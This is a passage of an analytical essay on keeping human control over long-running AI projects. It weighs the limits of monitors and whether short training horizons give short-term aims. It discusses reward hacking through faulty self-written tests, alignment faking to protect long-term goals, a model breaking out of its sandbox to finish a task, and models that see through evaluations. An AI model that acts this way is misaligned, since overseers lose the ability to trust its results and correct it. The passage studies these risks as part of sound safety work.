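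Reading the AI's work also takes time. The goal fits on a page, but judging 1,000 steps at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. A monitor like OpenAI's could reduce this. If it passed 5% of the steps to a person, she would spend about eight hours on them, and the project would go about 35 times faster. But she would see only the steps the monitor flagged as suspicious, and would miss any that broke no rule but took the project in a poor direction. She would be guarding against misconduct while the AI set the strategy. To keep control of the strategy, she would also have to read the file regularly and ask why the plan had changed. The last row of the table covers 25 weekly reviews of this kind.

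### Whether short training gives short aims

The comparison with an employee holds only if the parts have short-term aims. Barak and Edelman expect them to, because they think a trained system by default maximises whatever its training scored. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests for a task. Later, people also let it write the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for that, and pass easily from then on. They think this worry is unfounded because training scored each task separately and never made up for a sacrifice on one task with a gain on another.

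Farquhar and colleagues later tested something close to this case. In their test-writing experiment, the ordinary agent learned to cheat and the MONA agent did not. This result fits Barak and Edelman's prediction, but the experiment covered only two steps and took place in a setting like the one the agents had trained in.

Their reason weakens as training horizons get longer. They wrote that elaborate long-range plans become less likely with shorter training horizons and better-defined objectives. Shah said in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement learning over horizons of a week at most, and that he would expect such models to grab short-term reward and not develop long-term ambitions that lead them to seek power. But a week is much longer than one experiment or one lemma takes. A month later, OpenAI described models whose actions may unfold over weeks, though that is how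 long the models run, which can be far longer than the period over which a reward in training reinforces earlier actions.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith agrees that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the episode ends, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. If a model with such a goal gives up reward now for something later, training corrects it. But the correction fails if the model understands that it is being trained and earns full reward to protect its long-term goal, because its scores then look the same as those of a model that cares only about the episode. Carlsmith also has an intuition, without claiming to have proved it, that training on fairly long episodes makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely.

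He also sees a risk in using short episodes to teach a model to optimise for the long term. The short-horizon proposal runs this risk too, because a far-sighted overseer who rewards enabling steps is teaching the AI in this way. The AI may learn to care only about her approval, or it may come to care about the distant consequences themselves, as critics of process supervision fear.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which is more likely. OpenAI's model was more persistent than its predecessors, but the incidents OpenAI describes all concern the task at hand. It broke out of its sandbox to finish a submission, and nothing in the account suggests that it had any further goal once the submission was done. Poor memory may have caused some of the trouble, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs and behaved better after being trained to remember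 them.

A laboratory could check whether a model's aims extend past its current step by adapting Carlsmith's test, in which an agent can take 1 unit of reward today or pass 10 units to tomorrow's agent. Each time the laboratory lengthened the steps, it could offer the model a large gain on the next step in exchange for a small loss on the current one. A model that accepted would have an aim that extends past the current step. A refusal would be weaker evidence that the model had no such aim, because a model with long-term aims that recognised the test would have good reason to refuse.
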